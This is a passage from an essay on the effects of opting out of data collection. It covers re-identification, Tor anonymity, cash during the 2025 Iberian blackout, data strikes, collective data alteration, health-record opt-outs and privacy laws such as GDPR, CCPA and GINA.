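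Some facts are hard to predict even from a person's own data. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) estimated the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates. The correlation between estimated and actual income was at most 0.43, so the estimates accounted for about 18 percent of the differences in income between people. Adding facts such as age and education raised this to about 24 percent. Newer software might do better, but a company that had only posts by a person's friends would presumably do worse.

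A guess based on similar people is also less useful than a record for some purposes. Suppose a company correctly works out that 80 percent of people with friends like Ana's support a certain party. That is accurate enough for an advertiser, since one wasted advertisement in five costs little. But a consular officer looking for a hostile post would have nothing to quote, and Ana could truthfully say she had never written one. The guess could still hurt her if the officer acted on it anyway, especially if she is one of the 20 percent who don't support the party. In that case, opting out would have kept her real views private, but she would still have been judged on a guess about them.

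Identifying an account is different, because it can turn everything the account has posted into a record of one person's views. A wrong match would attribute a stranger's posts to the person named. At the setting where 99 percent of matches are correct, about 100 of every 10,000 people named would be matched to someone else's account.

### What partial refusal still prevents

Sharing less can make a person much harder to find, even if she still shares some things. In the test on film opinions, Lermen and colleagues compared Reddit users by how many films they had mentioned in both sets of forums. With 90 percent of its matches correct, the software found 48.1 percent of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both sets, but only 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both.

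People can also hide particular relationships. Social networks suggest friends by predicting which members know each other, and the same predictions can expose a relationship that two people have kept quiet. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* tested simple rules that members could follow to prevent this, even if they knew only the connections around them. Finding the best way to hide a relationship is too hard to compute, but the simple rules worked well. Unfriending a few carefully chosen people helped more than adding new friends, and the algorithms were easier to mislead in small or tightly connected networks. However, a company that kept the old list of friends could still use it.

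Each precaution blocks only some of the ways a person can become known. Vertesi's precautions during her pregnancy dealt with her relatives' posts and retailers' sales records, but would not have hidden her from a camera in a shop.

Starting again under a new name may help less than people expect. In the test on Reddit histories, the researchers left out a year of posts between the two halves of each history, so the software could not rely on people discussing the same news or passing troubles in both. The software still matched about a third of the histories, using lasting traits such as interests and circumstances. To avoid being recognized, someone who opens a new account would have to avoid her favorite subjects as well as her old name.

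## Whether people who opt out protect or harm others

Opting out may do little to protect a person's own privacy but still affect other people. Defenders say ordinary refusers may make people in danger harder to single out, keep cash and paper usable in emergencies, put pressure on companies that need data, and stay independent of systems that influence everyone else. Critics answer that refusers distort medical research and benefit from data that other people supply. Some of these effects would require millions of refusers, while others would require only a few dozen.

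### Cover for people in danger

A woman planning to leave a violent partner may need to read about shelters without him finding out. If hardly anyone else hides what they read online, hiding it may be enough to alert him. In the same way, it may alert police who are watching a dissident. As the base-rate example showed, an observer learns less from one person's opting out as the number of innocent people who opt out grows.

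Tor developers Dingledine and Mathewson work out this argument in detail in *Anonymity Loves Company*. Networks like Tor hide users among other users. An observer may see that Alice, Bob and Carol are all on the network, but not which of them is contacting Dave. The "anonymity set" is everyone who, as far as the observer can tell, might be contacting him. When newcomers join, the existing users become safer, even if they never communicate with the newcomers.

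An organization can't stay anonymous by building a network that only it uses. If a police force did this, every visitor arriving through the network would be identifiable as police. In slides by the Tor Project (2009), a hypothetical suspect notices such a visitor and thinks, "Looks like a cop." Police officers, companies and dissidents therefore all have a reason to share a network with people who merely dislike advertisers.

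Suppose a government knows that someone in a town used Tor to publish an article at 2 a.m., and 20 people there were using Tor at that hour. Each has a 1 in 20 chance of being the author. If 980 more residents start using Tor, the chance could fall to 1 in 1,000. But if only 30 of the newcomers are ever online at 2 a.m., the government has at most 50 suspects.

Newcomers can also fail to provide cover for others if they write in a different language or set up their software so badly that it reveals which sites they visit. An observer who sees where they go can rule them out when someone else visits a site anonymously. Dingledine and Mathewson conclude that even experts should want the software to be easy for beginners. They also warn against offering many settings, because a user with unusual ones stands out.

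In 2013, a Harvard student used Tor to email bomb threats before an exam. Tor hid where the emails came from, but few people had used it on the university's Wi-Fi in the hours before they arrived, and the university could see that he was one of them. He confessed when the FBI questioned him.

That case also illustrates the main objection, that a bigger crowd would have protected him too. A network cannot protect abuse victims without also protecting the people who threaten them. Dingledine and Mathewson write that the mix of users matters. Among a thousand Communists, a user would be anonymous but everyone would take him for a Communist, whereas among a thousand random citizens, such as cancer survivors, he would be hard to profile. Too many troublemakers could get the network shut down, or attract a powerful attacker willing to expose everyone to find a few.

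The argument that people who opt out protect others is sound, but nobody seems to have measured how much protection an ordinary person who opts out gives to someone at risk. The protection also depends on where the observer is looking. A commuter in Ohio who gives up her smartphone does nothing for a man in Xinjiang who has given up his, because the police there compare him with his neighbors. If they both use Tor, she may help hide him from someone watching the websites he visits, but not from someone watching his own connection.

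### Cash when the power fails

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power went out across mainland Spain and Portugal, in some places until the next morning. *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) compares transactions on that day and the next two with those on similar days earlier in the month.

| | April 28 | April 29 | April 30 |
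|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | −55% | +9% | +33% |
| Cash withdrawals from ATMs | −34% | +114% | +105% |
| Payments through the phone service Bizum | −75% | +78% | +132% |

Banknotes work without electricity or a network, and González Constán (2026), in *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, credits them with helping people get through the day of the outage. But people mostly had to rely on the cash they already had, because fewer than 4 percent of ATMs had an alternative power source and some working machines ran out of notes. The rush to withdraw money afterward suggests that many people wished they had been carrying more.

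It is hard to say how much cash helped, because banks have no record of purchases made with cash people already had. CaixaBank Research estimated that household spending fell by 34 percent that day, but its data came from card payments and cash withdrawals. Cash couldn't help customers whose shops had closed because the computers and scales didn't work. Card payments at small retailers fell by more than 80 percent at the worst moments. Large retailers did better, since they often had generators and some could approve card payments offline.

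Sweden has far fewer cash users to rely on. The Riksbank, the country's central bank, advises households in its *Recommendations to the general public regarding payments* to keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly $100) in cash for each adult. It also asks them to spend cash regularly so that the system for handling it survives and will work in a crisis or war. Just over 40 percent of households already had that much at home, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026). Finland, the Netherlands and Austria also recommend keeping a reserve, Il Sole 24 Ore reports.

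The Riksbank has good reason to want people to use cash and not just store it. Suppose a shop pays $600 a month to count, insure and transport cash. That comes to 20 cents per purchase if customers make 3,000 cash purchases a month, but $6 if they make only 100, and at that point the shop will probably stop accepting cash. The cash people keep at home would then be useless at that shop, even in a blackout.

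Someone who pays cash to avoid being tracked therefore helps her neighbors a little. So does someone who pays cash because she has no bank account, and there may be many more people in that position. In Spain, 57 percent of people used cash daily in 2025, so the few who use it to avoid tracking make little difference. They matter more in Sweden, where cash use is among the lowest in the European Union.

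A government can also preserve a fallback without relying on people who opt out. Since 1 July 2026, Swedish grocery shops and pharmacies with a staffed till have had to accept cash (Yttergren, *Ny kontantlag i matbutiker 1 juli 2026*, 2026). An agreement to extend offline card payments took effect the same day (Riksbank, *Payments Report 2026*, 2026). Offline cards would let people buy food in an outage, but the bank would still get a record of the purchase. Cash has drawbacks, including its use in crime, and the Riksbank wants to cap cash purchases in shops at 10,000 kronor, a limit that would hardly affect anyone buying groceries.

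Paper forms and staffed counters could also serve as a fallback, though there is less evidence about them. The pregnant woman in Bihar who twice found the server down could have collected her food if the center had kept a paper register. Clerks who handle paper every week can keep working when the computers fail, but an office that eliminated its forms and the staff trained to use them years ago can't restore them quickly.

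### What a data strike can do

A company with millions of users will not miss one person's data, but it might notice if many people withheld theirs together. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated this using ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. It compared strikes, in which people delete their ratings but keep using the site, with boycotts, in which they leave. The site can only show strikers films ranked by average score, because it no longer has their ratings.

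The researchers measured what share of the films users liked would appear high enough in their recommendations. In the smaller of two datasets, with 6,040 users, the software found 77.4 percent of these films when it had everyone's ratings. A boycott by 30 percent of users cut this to 53.9 percent, because people who left got no recommendations. A strike by 30 percent cut it only to 76.7 percent.

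Ranking films by their average score, with no personal data, would have found 76 percent. Personalization added only 1.4 points, and the strike wiped out half of that gain. Small improvements can still be worth a lot of money, and Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that personalization brought Netflix about $1 billion.

| Strike by 30% of users | Smaller dataset (1 million ratings) | Larger dataset (20 million ratings) |
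|---|---|---|
| People on strike | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalization lost, all users | 50% | 37% |
| Benefit lost by people not on strike | 25% | 4% |

In the larger dataset, the strike mostly worsened the strikers' own recommendations. The remaining users' ratings contained nearly everything the software needed to make recommendations for them. For the strike to hurt non-strikers as much as in the smaller dataset, 77 percent of users would have had to join it.

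A group with unusual tastes can do more damage, but mainly to people like its members. When half of the women went on strike, the loss for the other women was about four times as large as for men. When half of the users under 18 went on strike, the loss for the rest of that age group was nine times as large as for everyone else. A company could lose a whole group of customers this way, but women who rely on its service may not want to make it worse for other women.

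Vincent and colleagues considered a strike by 30 percent realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28 to 35 percent of consumers had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. Getting that many people to act against the same company at the same time would be much harder. The simulation also assumed that the company would delete the strikers' old ratings and retrain its software. *Data Leverage* (2020) notes that a strike's success depends on how far regulations force companies to do this. A company that can keep its old model loses little until the model goes out of date.

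An actual protest on Reddit ran into a similar problem. Moderators made over 8,000 forums private in what *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes as a protest against the company's data deals with AI developers. The immediate dispute, in 2023, was over what Reddit would charge outside software developers for access. Closing a forum hid its posts from the public, but Reddit still had them, and it introduced the charges anyway.

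AI developers may be able to do without data from many of the people who opt out. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared small language models trained with and without websites that had opted out of AI crawling. Leaving those sites out barely affected the models' general knowledge, but it made them worse at biomedicine when the missing sites included major publishers. A few owners of scarce material may therefore have more bargaining power than a large number of ordinary website owners.

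A count of websites that have opted out can overstate how many owners chose to. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that about three quarters of the opt-outs on its lists of Czech and Slovak sites came from a single platform's default setting. Many of those owners may not have known they had opted out. However, one company's decision achieved what would otherwise have required a large campaign.

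### Changing data instead of withholding it

A small group can have much more influence if its members coordinate to alter the data they supply. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, tested this on software that labels freelancers' résumés with skills such as web development. In some of the training résumés, they inserted a rare symbol, a small dash, after every 20 words and changed the label to a skill of their choice. The software then assigned that skill to new résumés that contained the symbol. This worked reliably with fewer than 125 altered résumés out of 25,000, or less than 0.5 percent.

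So few were enough because the software could learn what the symbol meant only from résumés that contained it, and nearly all of those belonged to the group. In the theory, if the software learns the patterns in its data perfectly, the share of people needed is at most

share = u / (1 − s + u)

where u is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol, and s is the success rate the group wants. For a success rate of 90 percent, a symbol found in one ordinary résumé in 1,000 requires about 1 percent of people to take part. A symbol found in one in 10,000 requires about 0.1 percent.

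A freelancer can usually edit her résumé but not the label the platform gives it. When Hardt and colleagues changed only the text of résumés that already had the chosen skill, they had to alter about 10 percent of those résumés to get the software to list the skill for a new résumé. That was 1 to 5 percent of the whole collection, depending on the skill. The software still did not reliably rank the skill first.

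Later research, *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024), showed that a group's success depends on which learning method the company uses. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that mistakes in carrying out a group's plan weakened its effect, so organizers may do better with a small, disciplined group than a large, careless one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) points out that real campaigns tend to split into several groups with different aims, but most of the theory assumes a single group.

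People also have to want to join. Suppose full success is worth 1 to each person, joining costs 0.1, and people who stay out still get 80 percent of the benefit. Joining then gets a person only the other 20 percent, so it is worthwhile only once the group is more than half successful. If outsiders got none of the benefit, joining would be worthwhile once the group was more than 10 percent successful. Hardt and colleagues suggest that someone may have to pay the early members until the group is large enough to sustain itself.

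All of these people gave the platform their data. A woman who refuses to upload a résumé has nowhere to put the symbol. The small numbers in this research therefore support the kind of obfuscation that Brunton and Nissenbaum recommend, but provide little evidence about the power of people who opt out.

### People whom systems cannot profile

Cohen feared that companies would steer people by watching how they respond and adjusting what they see. People who opt out might be harder to steer, and they might also show everyone else what life is like without it. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either effect in people who opt out.

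There is good evidence that an unexposed group can be useful. In an experiment called MusicLab, participants rated songs by unknown artists. Some could see which songs others had downloaded, while a control group could not. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) explains that the researchers used the control group's opinions to measure each song's quality, and found that quality poorly predicted which songs became popular. Without the control group, they could not have told whether a song became popular because of its quality or by luck.

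The MusicLab researchers decided who saw the download counts, whereas people who opt out make that choice themselves. If people without smartphones sleep better, it might be because they have no phone, or because calm, religious or well-organized people are more likely to do without one. People without smartphones also live among smartphone users, so they hear the same rumors and songs secondhand.

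Researchers can get a better comparison by paying ordinary users to stop. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users became less polarized in their political views and a little happier, but knew less about the news. This suggests that Facebook influenced its users. However, a four-week experiment can't show what happens to people who have never used such a service, and if everyone joins as a child, there will be no such people to study.

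It is also unclear whether people who opt out are influenced less or just differently. In the MovieLens simulation, strikers still got recommendations, which were the films with the highest average scores. A company that cannot profile someone may show them whatever is popular, which depends partly on what the company has been showing everyone else.

### Patients who withhold their records

In England, patients can stop the National Health Service from using their identifiable records for most research and planning. Opting out does not affect their own care. In 2021, a plan to collect records from family doctors caused a public row, and more than a million people opted out in June alone. The share of patients who had opted out rose from under 3 percent to about 5 percent and stayed near that level in the following years.

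The harm to research depends on how many people are missing and how much they differ from the rest:

error = share missing × (rate among the missing − rate among those who remain)

Suppose 10 percent of the patients who remain in a dataset have a certain illness, compared with 20 percent of those who opted out. If 5 percent of patients opted out, the true rate would be 10.5 percent, and researchers would underestimate it by half a point. If 40 percent of an ethnic group opted out, the true rate in that group would be 14 percent, and the error would be 4 points. A low national opt-out rate can therefore hide a large error in the data on a small community that has reasons to distrust the health service.

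Reviews find that people who share their records differ from those who don't, in ways that researchers can't easily correct for. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found differences in characteristics such as age, sex, income and health, but the direction and size of the differences varied between studies.

The way a hospital asks for consent can affect participation more than how patients feel about sharing. In 2023, Yvonne de Man and colleagues reviewed studies of consent to the reuse of health records. In one study that compared the two main methods directly, 21 percent of patients joined when they had to opt in, while about 96 percent stayed in when they were included by default and could opt out. Most of the patients missing from the opt-in group probably had no objection and just hadn't returned a form. Letting patients who firmly object opt out therefore harms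 research much less than requiring everyone to sign up.

Removing a person's details can occasionally expose someone else. Language models sometimes memorize email addresses from their training data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that when a developer removed the addresses people could extract from a model and retrained it, the new model could reveal other addresses that had been safe before. This is a flaw in the model, not the fault of the person who opted out, so developers need to check a model again after removing data.

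### Free riding

A driver who turns off location sharing can still avoid a traffic jam that an app detected from other people's phones. A patient who withholds her records may take a drug that researchers tested using other patients' records. If everyone opted out, there would be no traffic map and fewer discoveries, so people who share their data could reasonably feel exploited.

The data strikes give some idea of how much opting out harms other users. When 30 percent of users in the larger film dataset withheld all their ratings, the others lost only 4 percent of the benefit of personalization. Free riding on that scale did little harm, but for the same reason the strike had little power over the service that other users received. People who opt out can't easily argue both that a company will suffer without their data and that other people will hardly be affected.

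The loss would be greater for people in a poorly recorded group, where each member's data matter more. Even there, the person who refuses may have more at stake than those who share. A patient who fears that immigration officers will see her medical record has a stronger reason to refuse than one who can't be bothered to fill in a form. In insurance, refusing can help others, as when a careful driver refuses tracking and so helps pay for worse drivers.

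### Avoiding places that keep records

Fear of being recorded can drive people away from services they need. In 2014, the sociologist Sarah Brayne used two surveys of young Americans, with 15,170 and 8,894 respondents, to study what she called "system avoidance". People who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, all of which keep formal records that might help the authorities find someone.

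Brayne also found that people who had been in contact with the police were no less likely to take part in volunteer groups and religious congregations, which usually don't keep such records. Brayne made this comparison because police contact could be more common among people who are poor or isolated, and who would have used record-keeping services less anyway. The result makes general isolation an unlikely explanation.

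Some of the people in Brayne's study were probably shut out of institutions rather than avoiding records by choice. Employers often reject applicants with convictions, and banks may turn away people with little money, while churches will usually let anyone in. People who were shut out would count as data-poor but not as refusers. Her finding about medical care is stronger evidence of avoidance because the survey asked whether people had gone without care they thought they needed, though cost could still explain some of those cases.

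People who avoid a clinic because they fear how their records will be used suffer most, but others suffer too. A parent who stays away may not take her children there either, and an untreated infection can spread. The clinic's data will also include too few people like her, which makes its software less reliable for her neighbors. Telling them to share more would not help much if their fear is well founded. Keeping the clinic's files from the police might do more to help patients and improve the data.

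### How many refusers it takes

People who opt out can give cover to people at risk only if there are many of them and they resemble the person who needs protection. Keeping cash in use also takes many people, unless the law makes shops accept it. Withholding data works only if a large share of a company's users do it, about a third even in the small film dataset, unless a few people own something that is hard to replace. A comparison group could be as small as perhaps a few hundred people, but researchers would have to choose them at random. A coordinated group can change what a model learns with less than 1 percent of the data, but its members have to contribute data rather than opt out.

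The harm also depends on how many people opt out and whether they are concentrated in one group. Medical research usually suffers little when one patient in twenty opts out, but if nearly everyone in a small group does, researchers can have too little data to study that group.

Each person who opts out adds the most anonymity when few others have done so. The second person to use Tor in a town halves the chance that the first wrote an anonymous article, while the thousandth hardly changes it. People who opt out early therefore protect others the most, and they do so when opting out looks most suspicious.

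## Whether law can make refusal affordable

People who opt out often face higher prices, lost services or suspicion. Lawmakers can try to reduce these burdens. Peppet describes three kinds of rule that might stop unraveling, the process that makes silence look bad. A "don't ask" rule stops an insurer or employer from requesting a fact. A "don't tell" rule stops people from volunteering it. A "don't use" rule allows disclosure but forbids anyone to base a decision on the fact. Most privacy law instead gives people control over their own data.

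### Ten drivers under each rule

The ten drivers from the earlier example cost their insurer $100 to $1,000 a year, and each dislikes tracking as much as losing $200. Everyone paid $550 until five of them accepted a tracking device, which left the other five paying $800.

Suppose a new law gives drivers full control of their driving data, so the insurer needs a driver's permission to collect any of it. The law would change nothing, because the drivers who accepted tracking had already given permission. The driver who pays $500 would still agree to tracking, since refusing would raise her bill to $750.

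Banning insurers from asking for driving data does no better if drivers can buy their own devices and send in the results. Banning drivers from disclosing the data could work, but the law would have to stop the $100 driver from showing anyone her own record. If the law instead bans insurers from using the data to set premiums, she can send in whatever she likes, but the insurer must still charge everyone $550. Since disclosing doesn't lower her premium, drivers who stay silent don't pay more.

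| Driver's cost to the insurer | Bill with tracking allowed, plus $200 if tracked | Bill if the law bans use | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $300 | $550 | Loses $250 |
| $200 | $400 | $550 | Loses $150 |
| $300 | $500 | $550 | Loses $50 |
| $400 | $600 | $550 | Gains $50 |
| $500 | $700 | $550 | Gains $150 |
| $600 to $1,000 | $800 | $550 | Each gains $250 |

The three drivers who are cheapest to insure lose a total of $450, and the other seven gain $1,450. The net gain of $1,000 is the burden of tracking that five drivers no longer bear. The rest is a transfer from drivers who are cheap to insure to those who are expensive to insure. If nobody minded being tracked, the ban would only move money between drivers. The ban could also cause accidents, since the drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study drove more safely while tracked.

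Veld argues that privacy law can limit surveillance by governments and companies but cannot stop individuals from choosing to disclose. That is true of laws that give people control over their data, and mostly true of bans on asking for it. A ban on using the data removes the reward for disclosing it, so it doesn't need to stop anyone from disclosing. California's insurance rules work roughly this way. Car insurers there may use a device to check mileage, but not to set prices by speed or braking, which is why the industry needed a bill like AB 311.

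Veld's argument is stronger outside regulated business. An insurer files its prices with a regulator, who can check what went into them. Nobody can check why someone turned down a second date, and a landlord choosing among twenty applicants can easily give another reason for his choice.

Other legal scholars have also lost faith in individual control. Solove and Hartzog (2024) argue that the law can't empower individuals when the system makes them powerless, and should instead bring the collection and use of data under society's control. Schneier (2026), in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, quotes a paper that describes liability for harmful algorithms and strict limits on data collection as more promising.

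### Do not ask

US law forbids employers to ask job applicants about disabilities, and other rules bar questions about marital status. Such rules did not help Peppet's student, whose rival volunteered her own family plans. Peppet cites research showing that applicants' résumés often include personal details that employers may not ask for.

When applicants don't disclose something, employers may guess it. Many US states and cities have banned questions about criminal records on job application forms. The economists Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such bans took effect. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43 percent more after it. The employers apparently used race to guess who had a record,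 which hurt Black applicants who had none and could no longer say so on the form.

European law lets companies ask people for consent to use their data but limits how they may treat those who refuse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires consent to be freely given. When authorities judge whether it was, they must take "utmost account" of whether the company made its service conditional on consent to data use that the service did not need. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

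### Paying to refuse on Facebook

In November 2023 Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice that lawyers call "consent or pay". They could let the company use their data for personalized advertising, or pay for a version without ads, at first €9.99 a month on the web. At that price, refusing cost about €120 a year.

Meta could point to a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice from earlier that year, which held that users who refuse must get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view in *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024). It concluded that large platforms will usually fail to get valid consent if paying is the only alternative, and told them to consider a third, free option with ads that use less personal data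 or none. One reason was that people can't easily leave a network that all their friends use.

The European Commission was also enforcing the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest technology companies. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for the two-choice version, which had run until November 2024, RTÉ reports. By then Meta had added a free option with less personalized ads, and after further pressure it agreed to offer a clearer choice from January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025).

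So people who refuse no longer have to pay, but they still get a worse service. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, examines the January version. Users first choose between ads and a paid subscription, and only those who choose ads can then choose less personalized ones. Anyone who does may have their browsing interrupted by ad breaks and is less able to earn money through ads. BEUC objects that having less data doesn't require a company to add interruptions. Under the EDPB's test, a free version counts as equivalent only if it differs no more than the missing data makes necessary, so the ad breaks look hard to defend. Meta could argue that it needs them to make up for lost revenue, but the same argument would justify almost any penalty for refusing.

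BEUC also thinks Meta probably preselected the personalized option for many users, because it carried over the setting from the previous version. The Commission planned to collect evidence on how many people took the new option, which would help show whether users have a real choice. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which campaigns against "consent or pay", has said more than 99 percent of people consent when the alternative is to pay.

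The EDPB's opinion covers only large platforms, and Contentpass (2025), which sells "consent or pay" systems to publishers, complained that everyone else was still waiting for clear rules. *Position paper on the EDPBs ongoing work on ‘Consent or Pay Models* (2024), from the advertising trade body Alliance Digitale, accused the board of imposing restrictions through an opinion and misunderstanding the industry. Both organizations have money at stake, but small publishers have a reasonable case for "consent or pay". A newspaper earns little from readers who refuse both tracking and payment, and those readers can switch to another newspaper more easily than a Facebook user can move all her friends to another network. This argument is weaker if every newspaper offers the same two choices.

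A related case concerns whether Meta may call Facebook free. On November 19, 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina advised the Court of Justice that handing over data for commercial use can be a form of payment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A social network is not free when you pay with your data*, 2026). Her opinion does not bind the court, and it is in tension with the EDPB's position that personal data is not a tradeable commodity. But it might help refusers, since people who know they are paying with their data may look harder at the other options.

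The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that the member states had agreed on amendments to the GDPR. These would make a website wait four months after a refusal before asking again, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. They would also let companies develop AI using personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Many companies already rely on that ground, but its legality is disputed. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations come after that.

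### California's ban on retaliation

The California Consumer Privacy Act addresses the penalty for refusing more directly. If a consumer tells a business to stop selling her data, or uses another right under the act, the business may not retaliate by denying her service, charging her more or giving her worse quality. The ban also protects employees and job applicants.

The act makes a large exception. A business may charge different prices if the difference is reasonably related to what the consumer's data is worth to the business. It may also pay people for their data, as long as they opt in and the terms are not unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious. If someone declines such an offer, the business must wait a year before asking again.

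Suppose a supermarket earns $4 a month from a shopper's data and gives members of its loyalty program $4 off each month. A shopper who stays out pays $48 a year more than a member, and the act allows this. But the store could not offer $20 off for data worth $4 just to pressure people into joining. The act therefore limits the penalty for staying out but doesn't abolish it, and it allows the largest penalties where the data is most valuable. A store could justify a big discount for data that identifies an unusually profitable customer, and unraveling starts with such discounts.

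California's attorney general warned several large companies about their loyalty programs in 2022, but most of the penalties announced under the act have concerned opt-outs that were missing, broken or hard to use. In 2025, for example, Honda agreed to pay $632,500, partly because it had demanded too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out. These cases help refusers, because a right to refuse is worth little if using it takes half an hour. They provide less evidence of how regulators would treat a company that honored an opt-out and then charged for it.

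### Do not tell

Bans on volunteering information are rare. Peppet's main example is the rule that stops US banks from publishing the results of their official examinations. If healthy banks could advertise good reports, customers would rush to them, and weaker banks that might have recovered would collapse.

Few people would accept such a ban for themselves. In the United States, a law against putting true facts on one's résumé would violate the right to free speech. People who want the banned information can also infer it from other signals. For example, some American colleges promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid. But students who need aid are less likely to apply under early decision, which commits them to one college before they can compare aid offers. A college can therefore favor wealthier students by admitting more early applicants.

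Peppet also mentions a proposal to make disclosure impossible. Politicians might keep more honest diaries if they encrypted them so that even they could not open them in their lifetimes. During a scandal, nobody could then treat a president's refusal to release a diary as a sign of guilt. The same idea might protect users of AI assistants. If an assistant deleted its records every night, a landlord could learn nothing from the lack of a reference, provided he knew about the deletion and believed that the applicant had not chosen the assistant for that reason.

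### Do not use: genetic tests

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) is Peppet's best example of a ban on use. It stops US health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to set premiums or decide who gets coverage. It also bars employers with at least 15 workers from using this information in decisions about hiring, firing or pay. Because nobody gains anything by showing a health insurer an excellent test result, people who have never been tested don't have to explain why.

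GINA doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Some states have filled part of the gap, as Florida did in 2020.

The act also limits employers' requests for genetic information. In the best-known case, a Georgia warehouse company trying to find out who had been leaving feces on its premises asked two workers for cheek swabs in 2012. They agreed because they feared for their jobs, and the DNA cleared them. In 2015 a jury awarded them $2.2 million, which a legal cap then reduced. The federal agency that handles job discrimination gets only a few hundred GINA complaints a year, out of tens of thousands in total. That could mean that employers obey the law, or that workers rarely learn why they lost a job.

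A dispute over workplace health programs raised the question of how large a penalty makes a choice involuntary. Under rules from 2016, an employer could charge workers up to 30 percent of the cost of individual health coverage for withholding medical information, and the program would still count as voluntary. AARP sued, and in 2017 a federal judge found that the government had not justified the figure. The 30 percent rule lapsed at the start of 2019, and no clear limit has replaced it.

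Canada's 2017 law on genetic tests is broader, covering contracts of every kind, and it bars companies from demanding a test or its results. But a company may use results if the customer agrees in writing. A life insurer could therefore reward people who volunteer good results, and unraveling could begin with them. The American ban on using results covers fewer kinds of insurance but is harder to get around.

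Banning insurers from using information about their customers raises prices most where people can choose whether to buy insurance. In 2010, Emily Oster and colleagues found that Americans with the Huntington's disease mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. Insurers rarely asked about genetic tests at the time. If many people with bad results buy insurance and the insurer can't charge them more, prices rise for everyone, and people with good results may drop out. This matters less in health insurance, where most people join through an employer or a public program, and in car insurance, which drivers usually have to buy.

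Companies can also get around a ban on using one fact about a customer by using another that tends to go with it. Since December 2012, insurers in the EU have had to charge men and women the same. The economist Stephen McDonald found signs that British car insurers responded by adjusting young drivers' prices according to whether their occupations were mostly male or mostly female. A law against penalizing drivers who refuse tracking would face the same problem if, for example, those drivers tended to own older cars, because insurers could charge more for older cars.

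Peppet warns that bans on using personal information are hard to pass. Congress debated the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act for over a decade. Such bans are also paternalistic, since they override an exchange that both sides may want. Those that pass mostly protect people from discrimination over traits they cannot change, such as race, sex and genes. Legislators may feel less sympathy for someone who could accept a tracking device but refuses to.

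### Decisions made by machines

Some laws restrict how companies make decisions more than what information they use. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, another law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must usually let the person ask for a human to step in, state their case and contest the result.

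In 2023 the Court of Justice extended this right to credit scores, ruling that a German credit bureau was itself making an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on its score. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company almost €500,000 after the company failed to explain why its software had rejected creditworthy people for credit cards.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) suggest that even a platform's choice of what to show a user might count as such a decision, if the consequences are serious. When a user picks a feed that isn't based on profiling, the platform should stop collecting data to profile her. Her refusal would then end that collection, rather than only hide the effects of profiling from her.

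California's new rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. They cover lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but not insurance. A business that lets software replace or largely replace human judgment in these areas must tell people beforehand and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision, and employers are also exempt from offering it for some hiring tools.

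These rules require something like a manual override, but the human who steps in may have no more information than the software. An underwriter who sees only the same two loans will probably reach the same answer. The rules also wouldn't help everyone who dislikes dealing with software. In the experiment on AI job interviews, human recruiters made the final decisions, so California's rules probably wouldn't give an applicant who refused to talk to the machine the right to a human interviewer.

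### A right to do things offline

In June 2023, 94 percent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which expressly includes a right to a life offline. About 91 percent of voters in Neuchâtel approved a similar right in November 2024. Both provisions are short and mainly bind public authorities. Legislators and judges still have to decide whether an office must keep a counter open, and for how many hours a week. Sweden's cash rule for grocery shops is much narrower, but shoppers can easily tell when a shop is breaking it.

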